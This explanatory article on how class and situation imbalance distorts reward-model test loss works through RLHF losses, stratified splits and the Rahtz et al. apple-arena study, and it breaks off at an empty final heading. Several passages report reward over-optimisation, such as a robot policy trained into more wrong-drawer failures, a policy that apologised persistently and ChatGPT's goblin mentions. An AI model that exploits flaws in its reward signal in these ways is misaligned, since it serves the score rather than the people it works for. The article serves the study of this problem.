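# Reward model test loss under dataset imbalance: why held-out evaluation must be reweighted

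## What does a reward model's test loss measure?

A reward model is a learned function that scores states, actions or answers. Developers train one when they want an AI system to do something that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful reply or opening the right drawer. People judge examples of behaviour, and the reward model, a neural network, learns to reproduce their judgements as scores. A second system, the agent, then learns to behave in ways that score highly. Developers usually check the reward model by measuring its test loss, which is its average error on judged examples that they kept out of training.

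The most familiar setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A policy is the rule by which a language model picks its answers or a robot picks its actions. The last step changes the language model's policy, usually with a penalty that grows as the new policy moves further from the old one.

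Some agents use the scores without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and returns the one that scores highest. Planning works similarly. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent simulates 128 random action sequences at a time and starts on the one with the highest predicted reward.

### Two losses and an accuracy

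A loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, and its form depends on what the human supplied. If the human supplied a rating $y$ and the model's score is $\hat r$, the loss is usually the squared error, $(\hat r - y)^2$. Suppose a person rates a moment of behaviour 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the model predicts 0.5, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. If it predicts 0.2, the error is twice as large and the loss is four times as large, 0.36.

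Ratings are hard to give consistently. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that annotators often have no clear way to put a number on an example, and that choosing the better of two takes less effort. Language-model developers therefore mostly collect comparisons, and they connect comparisons to scores through the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another at $\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable amounts to minimising the average of

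$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and if they are equal, it is 0.69. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on their difference. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. The textbook also notes that the loss does not directly measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. A model can achieve a very low loss by ranking bad answers above worse ones.

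Ranking accuracy is simpler than the pairwise loss, and most benchmarks report it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the proportion of answer pairs that the model puts in the same order as the true reward. It doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the model's two scores, so correct orderings by 0.1 and by 3 each count as one success, although their pairwise losses are 0.64 and 0.05.

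None of these measures shows whether the human was right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and gives the example of an annotator who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from earlier RLHF work, either between annotators or between annotators and researchers. They also construct a case in which honest comparisons mislead. Annotators always recognise that actions of type A are worth 1, but they recognise that actions of type B are worth 10 in only 40% of examples and mistake the value for 0 in the other 60%. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model with the lowest attainable loss scores A above B by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, even though B has the larger expected reward. That loss is about 0.67, hardly better than the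 0.69 of a model that scores A and B equally. A high test loss can therefore come from a poor model or from judges who disagree, and the loss alone does not show which.

### What a held-out average estimates

A large network can memorise its training examples, so its error on them is a poor guide to its error on new ones. Developers deal with this by dividing the judged data before training starts. The model learns from the training set, and they compute the loss on the test set. With $n$ test examples and a loss of $\ell_i$ on example $i$, the naive test loss is the plain average:

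$$L_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i.$$

Let $D$ be the process that produced the data. If the test examples are independent draws from $D$, and nobody has used them to train the model or to choose between models, then the expected value of this average equals the expected loss under $D$. This guarantee applies only to $D$, which depends on who wrote the prompts, which system produced the answers or video clips, what instructions the annotators had, and which examples somebody threw out as too blurry to judge. A bigger test set brings the average closer to the expected loss under $D$, but it doesn't make $D$ more like the conditions in which the agent will work.

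The mismatch is routine for language models. Razin and colleagues observe that during RLHF, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, whereas benchmarks use fixed prompts with answers from other sources. If the two differ substantially, benchmark accuracy can mislead, even if the benchmark shares no examples with the reward model's training data.

### The average as a sum over groups

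Now sort the test examples into groups so that each example falls in exactly one. A group might be a situation, such as "close to a hazard", or a subject, such as mathematics. Let $n_g$ be the number of test examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ their average loss. The losses in group $g$ then add up to $n_g L_g$, and so

$$L_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g = \sum_g p_g L_g.$$

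The fraction $p_g$ is the group's natural share. A random split reproduces the full dataset's shares only approximately, which matters when a group has few examples. If 900 of 1,000 test examples have an average loss of 0.10 and the other 100 have an average loss of 0.60, the naive test loss is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15.

The naive test loss weights each group $g$ by $p_g$, which reflects how often that kind of example appeared in the data, not how much the group matters. If the loss in a group rises by some amount, the naive test loss rises by $p_g$ times that amount, however the groups are drawn. Several alternative weightings could be defended as better.

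Ranking accuracy obeys the same identity, with a 1 or a 0 for each pair in place of the loss. So does a popular summary score for models that must tell successes from failures, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use this to take apart the results of Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of robots. The robot's task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some failed runs opened a different drawer, while most of the rest made little progress. Write $\lambda$ for the wrong-drawer share of all failures. Then

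$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{other failures}}.$$

Before any training on Robometer's scores, 82.8% of runs failed, including 14.1% that opened the wrong drawer, so wrong-drawer runs made up a fraction $\lambda$ of about 0.17 of all failures. The overall AUROC was 0.850, but it was above 0.9 against the other failures and 0.539, close to chance, against the wrong-drawer failures.

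### Three kinds of imbalance

People use "imbalanced data" for several different things, and the identity applies to each of them with a different choice of groups.

Imbalance between situations means that the states or events of interest are rare in the data available for labelling. In the study by Rahtz and colleagues, whose agent had to collect apples, only about 10 of the first 500 randomly generated clips showed the agent eating an apple. This was because random behaviour seldom leads to an apple, not because of a labelling problem.

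Labels are imbalanced when one of the answers a model can give is correct much more often than the others. The robot policy in *CriticHack* started with a success rate of 17.2%, so a model that labeled every run a failure would have been right 82.8% of the time. Pairwise data have no direct equivalent, because every pair contains one preferred and one rejected answer, but the kinds of rejected answer can still be imbalanced. If all of them are obviously bad, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness, and a test set from the same source will hardly show the gap.

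Imbalance between task categories usually comes from the people who assemble a dataset. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six categories:

| Category | Prompts | Natural share |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 26.5% |
| Factuality | 475 | 25.5% |
| Safety | 450 | 24.1% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 9.8% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 8.6% |
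| Ties (several equally good answers) | 102 | 5.5% |

A plain average over prompts would give Focus nearly five times the weight of Ties only because Focus has more prompts. Malik and colleagues avoid this by scoring each category separately and taking the unweighted mean of the six scores.

A dataset can have all three at once, and correcting one may leave the others unchanged. For example, giving successes and failures equal weight in the drawer data would still leave wrong-drawer runs at 17% of the failures.

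### Why an error's frequency is a poor guide to its harm

Weighting test examples by their natural share can be reasonable for an ordinary predictor. For example, the naive test loss is the right measure for a model that reads handwritten postcodes if the mix of handwriting is the same in use as in testing and every misreading is equally harmful. A reward model violates the first condition by design, because training a policy on its scores changes the mix of responses it scores.

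In the standard theory, the optimal new policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting policy, $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Suppose all answers to a prompt deserve the same score, and the reward model scores them correctly except for one kind, 1% of the starting policy's answers, which it scores 0.5 too high. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the weight of those answers by $e^5 \approx 148$, and their share rises from 1% to about 60%. If the model had scored them 0.5 too low, their share would have dropped below 0.01%. Both errors add the same 0.0025 to the naive test loss, because the squared error is 0.25 in either case.

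The drawer experiment shows a milder version of this. Robometer gave wrong-drawer runs an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 it gave successes and far above the mean of 0.32 over all runs. When Luo and colleagues trained the policy on these scores, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion also raised successes but left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

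Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that, in their model of this kind of optimisation, errors among the highest-scoring answers dominate the result. A reward model that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest still yields a nearly optimal policy at moderate amounts of training. One that misgrades the top answers may look acceptable early in training and then collapse. Errors are harmless in this calculation when they only change the order of mediocre and bad answers that all receive low scores. Giving a bad answer a high score is a harmful error, however rare that kind of answer was in the data.

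The damage is generally called over-optimisation. The policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the improvement $M$ human comparisons can support grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, even with ample optimisation.

Language models provide plainer examples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had come to score apologies highly. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a more benign problem, ChatGPT's increasing mentions of goblins, to a reward signal for its optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for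 the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply.

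## How can a low test loss hide failure in rare situations?

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a robot moves around an arena with apples to collect and hazards to avoid. People rate frames of its video from −1 to 1, and two reward models learn to predict the ratings. The test set has 1,000 frames, and the loss is mean squared error.

| Situation | Frames | Natural share | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
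|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neither | 920 | 92% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Near a hazard | 50 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Near an apple | 30 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The naive test losses are

$$L_A = 0.92 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.03 \times 0.25 = 0.0267,$$

$$L_B = 0.92 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.06 + 0.03 \times 0.05 = 0.0321.$$

A's test loss is 17% lower, so a developer choosing by test loss would keep A. But near hazards, the typical error (the square root of the loss on those frames) is about 0.45 for A and 0.24 for B. If a frame at the edge of a cliff deserves a reward of −0.8, A might give it −0.35.

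A has the lower naive loss because it is slightly better on the empty frames, which make up 92% of the data. Its advantage of 0.02 there contributes 0.0184 to the comparison, while B's much larger advantages near hazards and apples contribute only 0.0070 and 0.0060. The result also depends on how the video was collected. If the two rare groups made up more than about 11% of the frames instead of 8%, in the same proportion to each other, B would have the lower naive loss with no change to either model.

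*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes a real case of this in a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUROC was 0.87, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for the untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

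A model's failure on rare cases will barely move the average, but models don't always fail on rare cases. In a second X-ray dataset, images with surgical hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model detected them better than average because metal is easy to see. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases but had subtle signs and unreliable labels.

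### Why an honest random split does not help

A random split makes the test set resemble the training set, so rare situations are a small part of both. Training follows the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the network change the loss fastest. The gradient of an average loss is itself an average:

$$\nabla L = \sum_g p_g \nabla L_g.$$

In the example, the frames near apples have an average weight of 3% in each training update and the same weight in the test loss. Training therefore does little to correct the network's errors on these frames, and any errors that remain add little to the test loss the developer sees.

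Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, describe the same problem in a driving model. The model imitates human drivers instead of scoring them, but its training loss is also an average over frames. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of those frames and pulling away from rest in about 2.8%. They argue that the average position error hides failures in both, although a missed brake is far more serious than slightly imperfect cruising. When they gave rare frames more weight in training, the average error over the next three seconds fell slightly, from 0.274 to 0.264 metres in traffic-light scenes and from 0.268 to 0.259 metres elsewhere. The conflict between models A and B is therefore possible but not inevitable, because giving rare cases more weight sometimes doesn't worsen performance on common ones.

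Class imbalance also delays learning of the rare classes. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks trained on imbalanced data initially assign almost every example to the majority class. Their training accuracy on the minority class fell to 0% before it recovered. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) shows the same delay on handwritten digits. The minority classes' loss rose at first, and their test accuracy improved only after 100 training steps. With a reweighted training loss, the losses of both groups fell together. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022), ordinary gradient descent can reduce every class's loss from the start only under a restrictive condition on the angle between the classes' gradients. Otherwise, the early steps reduce the majority's loss but increase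 the minority's.

A bigger network may not help if the training data lack the relevant failures. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, finds that robot reward models learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificially constructed failures, and that larger versions of a model score about the same as smaller ones. General vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than an object delivered to the wrong place, an error similar to opening the wrong drawer. A test set drawn from the same demonstrations would also contain few of those errors.

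### When the test set contains no rare cases at all

A random split can also leave a small group out of the test set altogether, so that the group contributes nothing to the average loss. Rahtz and colleagues warn that a naive split of their data could put every instance of an apple being eaten in the training set.

Suppose 10 of 500 clips show the key event, and a developer picks 50 clips at random for testing. The test set misses the event if all 10 clips land among the 450 training clips. The first does so with probability 450/500. Given that, 449 training places remain among 499, so the second does so with probability 449/499, and so on:

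$$P(\text{none in test}) = \frac{450}{500} \times \frac{449}{499} \times \cdots \times \frac{441}{491} \approx 0.35.$$

For a 20% split, the product runs from 400/500 to 391/491 and is about 0.10. If $f$ is the test fraction and $k$ clips show the event, the chance that the test set contains none of them is approximately $(1-f)^k$. With 10 event clips, this gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for a 10% split and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 for a 20% split. To reduce the risk below 5%, a developer would need about 29 event clips with a 10% split, or 14 with a 20% split. Even if the event appears in the test set, it may appear in only one clip. With 10 event clips and a 10% split, the chance of getting at most one in the test set is about 74%.

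Shuffling individual frames instead of clips would make a complete miss very unlikely, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the network would train on close copies of the test frames. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026), which trains a reward model on videos of robot successes and failures, keeps all examples from one run on the same side of the split. The number of chances to catch a rare event then equals the number of runs that contain it, however many frames each run has.

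Sorted data can produce the same failure without any bad luck. *Cross-validation*, a page in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example with 45 common cases followed by 5 rare ones. The library's basic method divides them, in order, into three test sets. The first two contain no rare cases, and the third contains all five, leaving none in its training set.

Some metrics, such as the AUROC, are undefined when a class is missing from the test set, which makes the problem visible. An average loss can still be computed, and it may even be lower. In the example, removing the 30 apple frames would lower A's naive loss from 0.0267 to 0.0198, because A's loss is highest on those frames. B's naive loss would hardly change, at 0.0315.

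Rare cases can also go missing before anyone splits the data. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give the example of small firms that go bankrupt and vanish from the records, which makes bankruptcy look rarer among small firms than it is. They simulated this by deleting minority cases from nearly balanced datasets, mostly in particular regions of the data. Models trained on the remaining data did better than models trained on the original data in the regions that had kept their minority cases, but considerably worse on the full population. When the test data had the same deletions, the scores were too high and favoured models that had fitted the pattern of deletions. The same could happen with reward-model data if, say, annotators skip blurry clips and the clips are blurriest when the robot falls. No way of splitting the remaining clips would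 reveal that others were missing. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that the recorded data alone cannot separate the true frequency of a class from the chance that its cases were recorded, so correcting the problem requires outside information, such as targeted labelling.

### Stopping, tuning and ranking

Developers use held-out losses to make decisions long before they publish one. They usually measure these losses on a validation set, a second held-out portion of the data, so that the test set stays untouched until the end. The loss is averaged the same way on both sets.

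The delay in learning rare cases affects early stopping more than any other decision. During training, the developer saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, stops when the validation loss has not improved for some time, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Suppose that in the arena example, further training would cut the loss near hazards by 0.03 but raise the loss on empty frames by 0.002, because the network starts to fit noise in them. The naive loss then rises by 0.92 × 0.002 − 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0003. If this continues, training stops, even though the loss near hazards was falling fifteen times as fast as the loss on empty frames was rising.

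*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis, compares stopping rules on a deliberately biased sentiment dataset. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest average validation error gave a robust accuracy of 0, meaning that the model got nothing right in its worst group. Using the average to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, did less harm. Other work on classifiers also found that selecting models by their average performance hurts the worst group. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), every method's worst-group accuracy dropped when the researchers selected models by average validation accuracy, and *Change is Hard* (2023) cites an earlier study that found a drop of more than 20%.

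Reward models are still normally selected by an average metric. Zhao and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the lowest average error in predicting how far a robot has progressed through its task. Their model also has to identify the type of failure and whether the robot recovered. They trained it with several weightings of these objectives. The version with the lowest progress error (0.0907, against 0.0956 for their default) was worse than the default at all four kinds of failure diagnosis, though by at most 1.4 percentage points. Choosing the weighting by progress error alone would have given up some of the ability that the dataset was meant to provide.

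Choosing a model by its worst-group loss instead can fail when there is little data. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) describes an experiment in which one candidate had the lower total loss and another had the lower worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning on either criterion improved that criterion. With 260 points, tuning on worst-group loss was unreliable, and one method ended up with a higher worst-group loss than when the researchers tuned it on total loss. A loss estimated from a few examples is noisy, and this also applies to the loss on the 30 apple frames.

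A criterion that picks good checkpoints also may not be a good guide to when to stop training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested this on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When training ran to the end, choosing a checkpoint by the metric of interest often worked at least as well as choosing by a validation loss. Using the same metric to decide when to stop sometimes left the final model further from the best one available. These results tentatively suggest that developers should let training run on and save checkpoints, then look at the losses by group.

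Rankings of finished models have the same weakness. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested three cell-classification models on three datasets. In all nine combinations, overall accuracy was higher than the share of rare cells identified correctly, so accuracy alone would have overstated how well the model handled rare cells. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard industry leaderboards rarely publish results by group.

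### Would a constant do as well?

Whether a loss of 0.03 is low depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is a constant predictor, which gives every frame the same score. Under squared error, the best constant is the mean rating, and its loss is the variance of the ratings.

Suppose the ratings in the example are 0 on empty frames, −0.8 near hazards and 0.8 near apples. Always predicting the mean, −0.016, gives a loss of 0.051. Model A's loss of 0.0267 is about half of that, so A has learned something. But if the test set has only five frames near hazards and five near apples, the best constant prediction is 0, and its loss is 0.0064, well below Model A's. This predictor is no better than the first constant, and its loss is lower only because fewer frames have ratings far from its prediction. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced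 Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate and detect none of the events if they make up 1% of cases.

Real networks pass through this state. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that image classifiers first learn the best constant answer and only later learn to distinguish between inputs. It also proves that a simplified class of networks must learn in this order. Some models move back towards a constant answer later in training. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a model for checking mathematical solutions came to judge nearly every solution false after training on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong.

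A reward model that can't clearly beat the constant prediction has learned little of use, whatever its loss. But beating it by a wider margin doesn't make a model better everywhere. Model A removes 48% of the constant's error and model B only 37%, yet A is worse near hazards and apples. For pairwise comparisons, the constant's loss is always 0.69, however unbalanced the prompts are. A crude rule, such as always preferring the longer answer, is a more demanding baseline there.

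### When is the naive loss the right number?

Let $q_g$ be the share of situation $g$ in actual use, and let $c_g$ be the harm done by one unit of loss there. The expected harm from the model's errors is then

$$\sum_g q_g c_g L_g.$$

If $q_g = p_g$ and $c_g$ is the same everywhere, this is the naive test loss times a constant, so the naive loss ranks models correctly. Those are the two conditions from the postcode example, and meeting only one may not be enough. In the arena, even if the robot met hazards and apples exactly as often as they appear in the test set, B would be the better choice if errors near them were more than about 1.4 times as harmful as errors on empty frames, and most people would consider misjudging a cliff edge worse than that.

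The two conditions could also fail in ways that cancel out, if a situation were half as common in use as in the data and errors in it were twice as harmful. That can't be relied on. A safer exception is a model that has a lower loss than another in every group, because its weighted average loss is then lower under any weights. Checking for this requires the loss for each group, but not agreement on how harmful each error is.

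Some uses of a reward model meet both conditions. For example, a laboratory might have people rate a random sample of clips from a large archive, then use a reward model to estimate the archive's average rating. Misjudging an apple then matters no more than misjudging a patch of floor, so the naive loss on the rated sample is the right measure of the model's typical error. It is no longer the right measure once the laboratory trains a robot on the same scores.

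## How did the 2022 apple-collection study build its test set?

Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI encountered the imbalance problem while working on safe exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to fall off a cliff before it can learn to avoid cliffs. Their paper, published in January 2022, tested a way for the agent to learn to avoid them from simulated falls. The method needs a reward model, and two of the paper's appendices describe how the researchers grouped the data by situation to train and test that model.

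Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) and called it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". They tested it on handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a two-dimensional car-racing game, using a program in place of a human judge. Rahtz and colleagues applied it in a three-dimensional world and hired people as judges.

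### The arena and its simulator

The agent saw the arena through first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels, and could turn or move forwards and backwards. It ate an apple by moving close to it. Two apples lay in the open, and a third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. An episode lasted at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

The arena had two versions, each with a different hazard. In one, it had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determined a standard learning agent's reward. The agent could raise its reward by pushing the blocks apart, so any contact with them counted as unsafe. Each version came in three sizes. In larger arenas, the apples stayed in the same place but the hazards were further away.

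Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours recording about 15,000 runs, with instructions to explore widely and avoid the hazards. The simulator was a neural network trained on these recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.

Rahtz and colleagues could also have used a good enough simulator to check whether the finished agent was safe, by running the agent inside it and watching. They judged theirs too poor for this because long simulations lost coherence and did not match the real arena closely enough. They therefore assessed the simulator and the reward model separately, and their assessment of the reward model included its loss on held-out data. Simulators have improved since. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used a video model to rank eight versions of a robot policy accurately, although the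 model underestimated their success rates.

### Drawing a reward curve

The labels were reward sketches, a format that Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) developed for robot arms in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. The annotator draws a curve under a video, and the curve's height at each moment is the reward. The video plays forwards or backwards to follow the cursor. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

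In the apple study, contractors sketched rewards for 50-frame clips, spending about 90 seconds on each. The drawing panel ran from −10 to 10, corresponding to rewards from −1 to 1. The instructions asked for 0 if no apple was visible or the picture was too blurry to make out, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 7.5 as the agent moved closer still, and 10 only when it was very close. If the agent was too close to a hazard, contractors were to draw −10, even if an apple was nearby. They were told not to draw values between −10 and 0.

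Cabi and colleagues had found that annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others, but often disagreed on the overall scale, so they trained their reward model mainly on the order of frames within an episode. Rahtz and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the sketched values, with squared error as the loss, so a shift in someone's scale would count as an error. They asked contractors to use the same heights in every video. Only one contractor drew the sketches in each round of feedback, which avoided disagreement within a round. But if that contractor consistently misjudges distances, the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, and the test loss can't reveal it.

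### Two rounds of feedback

For the first round, the researchers fed random actions into the simulator and had the contractor sketch rewards for 500 of the resulting clips, which gave about 20,000 values. Only about 10 of these clips showed an apple being eaten, and the figure was similar in all six arenas.

They then trained a first reward model and used it to find 200 more informative clips. They started from a sequence of actions, calculated how small changes to it would affect the predicted reward, and adjusted the actions step by step to raise or lower that reward. This gave 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low, and about 5,000 more values. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) explain why both extremes are useful: clips with high predicted reward can expose behaviour the model wrongly scores as good, and clips with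 low predicted reward add unsafe states the model needs to learn about.

### Sorting the frames

Rahtz and colleagues broke the sketches into single time steps, pooled them, and sorted the pool into three groups by sketched value. They then filled each training batch with fixed proportions of the groups:

| Group | Sketched value | What the instructions put there | Share of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
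| Close to an apple | 0.7 to 1.0 | Apples at 7.5 or 10 on the panel | 0.4 |
| Close to a hazard | −1.0 to −0.5 | Everything at −10 | 0.3 |
| Close to neither | −0.5 to 0.7 | Blank walls, blurred frames, apples at 2.5 or 5 | 0.3 |

If the contractor followed the instructions, no values lie between −1 and 0, so any boundary in that gap would give the same groups as −0.5.

The boundary at 0.7 is less natural, because the sketches rise continuously as the agent approaches an apple. Two nearly identical frames with values of 0.69 and 0.71 fall into different groups. An apple rated 5 on the panel, which the instructions call "close", counts as "close to neither". The groups therefore depend on the person's rating, not measured distance.

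Values around 0.7 mattered in practice because the agent's bonus for eating apples depended on them, although the paper does not give this as the reason for the cut. Sketches based on distance would have taught the agent to walk up to an apple and stay there. To make it eat the apple, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. A reward model that predicted 0.6 beside an apple would never have triggered the bonus.

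Each batch held 64 time steps, so about 26 came from the apple group and 19 from each of the others. Apples got the largest share because Rahtz and colleagues considered them the most important situation. In terms of the gradient formula from the previous section, this replaces the natural shares $p_g$ with fixed weights:

$$\nabla L_{\text{train}} = 0.4\,\nabla L_{\text{apple}} + 0.3\,\nabla L_{\text{hazard}} + 0.3\,\nabla L_{\text{neither}}.$$

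This sampling repeats time steps from small groups many times. Training ran for 20,000 batches, or about 512,000 draws from the apple group. If that group had contained 1,000 time steps, the network would have seen each of them about 500 times, but each step in a "neither" group of 20,000 only about 19 times. A low training loss near apples would therefore be weak evidence of a low loss on new frames near apples.

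### Splitting each group separately

The researchers used a stratified split, dividing each of the same three groups of sketched data into a training part and a test part. They did this because a naive split could, as described earlier, put every example of an apple being eaten into the training set. They wrote that splitting by group makes the test loss "representative of all situations of interest".

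Pooling single time steps makes it unlikely that the test set will have no frames close to apples, but it also puts near-identical frames in both the training and test sets. Stratifying the split fixes the number of near-apple frames in the test set. If the pool had 50 of these frames and a tenth of the pool went to testing, an ordinary random split could easily pick three or eight of them, while a stratified split would always pick five.

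But no group is made up of frames showing an apple being eaten, the event that worried the researchers. A frame just before the apple vanishes goes in the apple group, and the next frame is grouped with the blank walls because its value is 0. The split guarantees that the test set includes frames close to apples, but some or all of those frames may come from clips in which the agent approached an apple and never reached it.

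### What the paper leaves out

A stratified split puts every situation in the test set but doesn't make them equally common there. Suppose the pool had 500 frames near a hazard, 300 near an apple and 9,200 near neither. Taking a tenth of each group gives 50, 30 and 920, the same counts as in the previous section's invented test set. Model A had the better plain average on that set, even though it was much worse near hazards and apples.

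How the researchers averaged the test loss therefore matters, but they don't state their method. They may have taken a plain average over the test frames, weighted the groups equally, or reused the training proportions. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the invented model A would have a loss of 0.163 and model B a loss of 0.047, so the ranking would reverse. A plain average would also be hard to compare with the training loss. Model A's plain average is 0.027, and a developer who saw that next to a balanced training loss of 0.16 might think the model did better on new data than on its training data, when only the weights differed.

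The paper also omits the size of the test set and the number of frames in each group. It describes the problem clearly and offers a reasonable remedy, but it doesn't compare the stratified loss with the loss from a naive split, so it doesn't show how much difference the remedy made. Rahtz and colleagues report that their test loss correlated relatively poorly with the agent's performance.

Reddy and colleagues had been more explicit about error rates. A program supplied their labels, so they could build a dataset with balanced classes of good, unsafe and neutral states. In the navigation task, they measured how many unsafe states their model detected and how many neutral or unsafe states it misclassified as good. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, but models trained on an agent's ordinary behaviour detected none, because the agent started in one corner and rarely reached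 the trap in the opposite one.

*FLORA* (2026), which has human labels for individual time steps, also reports results on failures separately. Its test set contains 40 held-out robot episodes with 4,861 labelled steps. Its reward model found 53.3% of the steps at which the robot was failing, and no competing model found more than 11.7%.

### Where the natural shares came from

Even published group sizes would not have shown how often an agent meets each situation, because the second round of clips deliberately added extreme cases. Suppose that 4% of the first 20,000 values were close to a hazard, as were 50% of the 5,000 values in the second round. The share of values close to a hazard would then rise from 4% to 13%, even if the arena and agents stayed the same. Another 200 clips with low predicted reward would raise it again.

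This distortion is useful for training. Reddy and colleagues chose clips with low predicted reward partly to balance the data, in which unsafe states were otherwise rare. In the car-racing game, leaving these clips out hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind. *RoboReward* (2026) corrects a similar imbalance in robot data by constructing failures and partial successes from recordings that mostly show success. But if the test set comes from the same enriched pool, a plain average over it weights hazards by how many clips the researchers chose to add.

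Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, point out that ReQueST's repeated search for informative clips is slow. In their method, a user drives a car in the learned simulator for a few minutes, and pairs of segments are drawn at random from those drives for comparison. The share of crashes in the data then depends on how recklessly the user drives rather than on an optimiser.

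### How the agent performed

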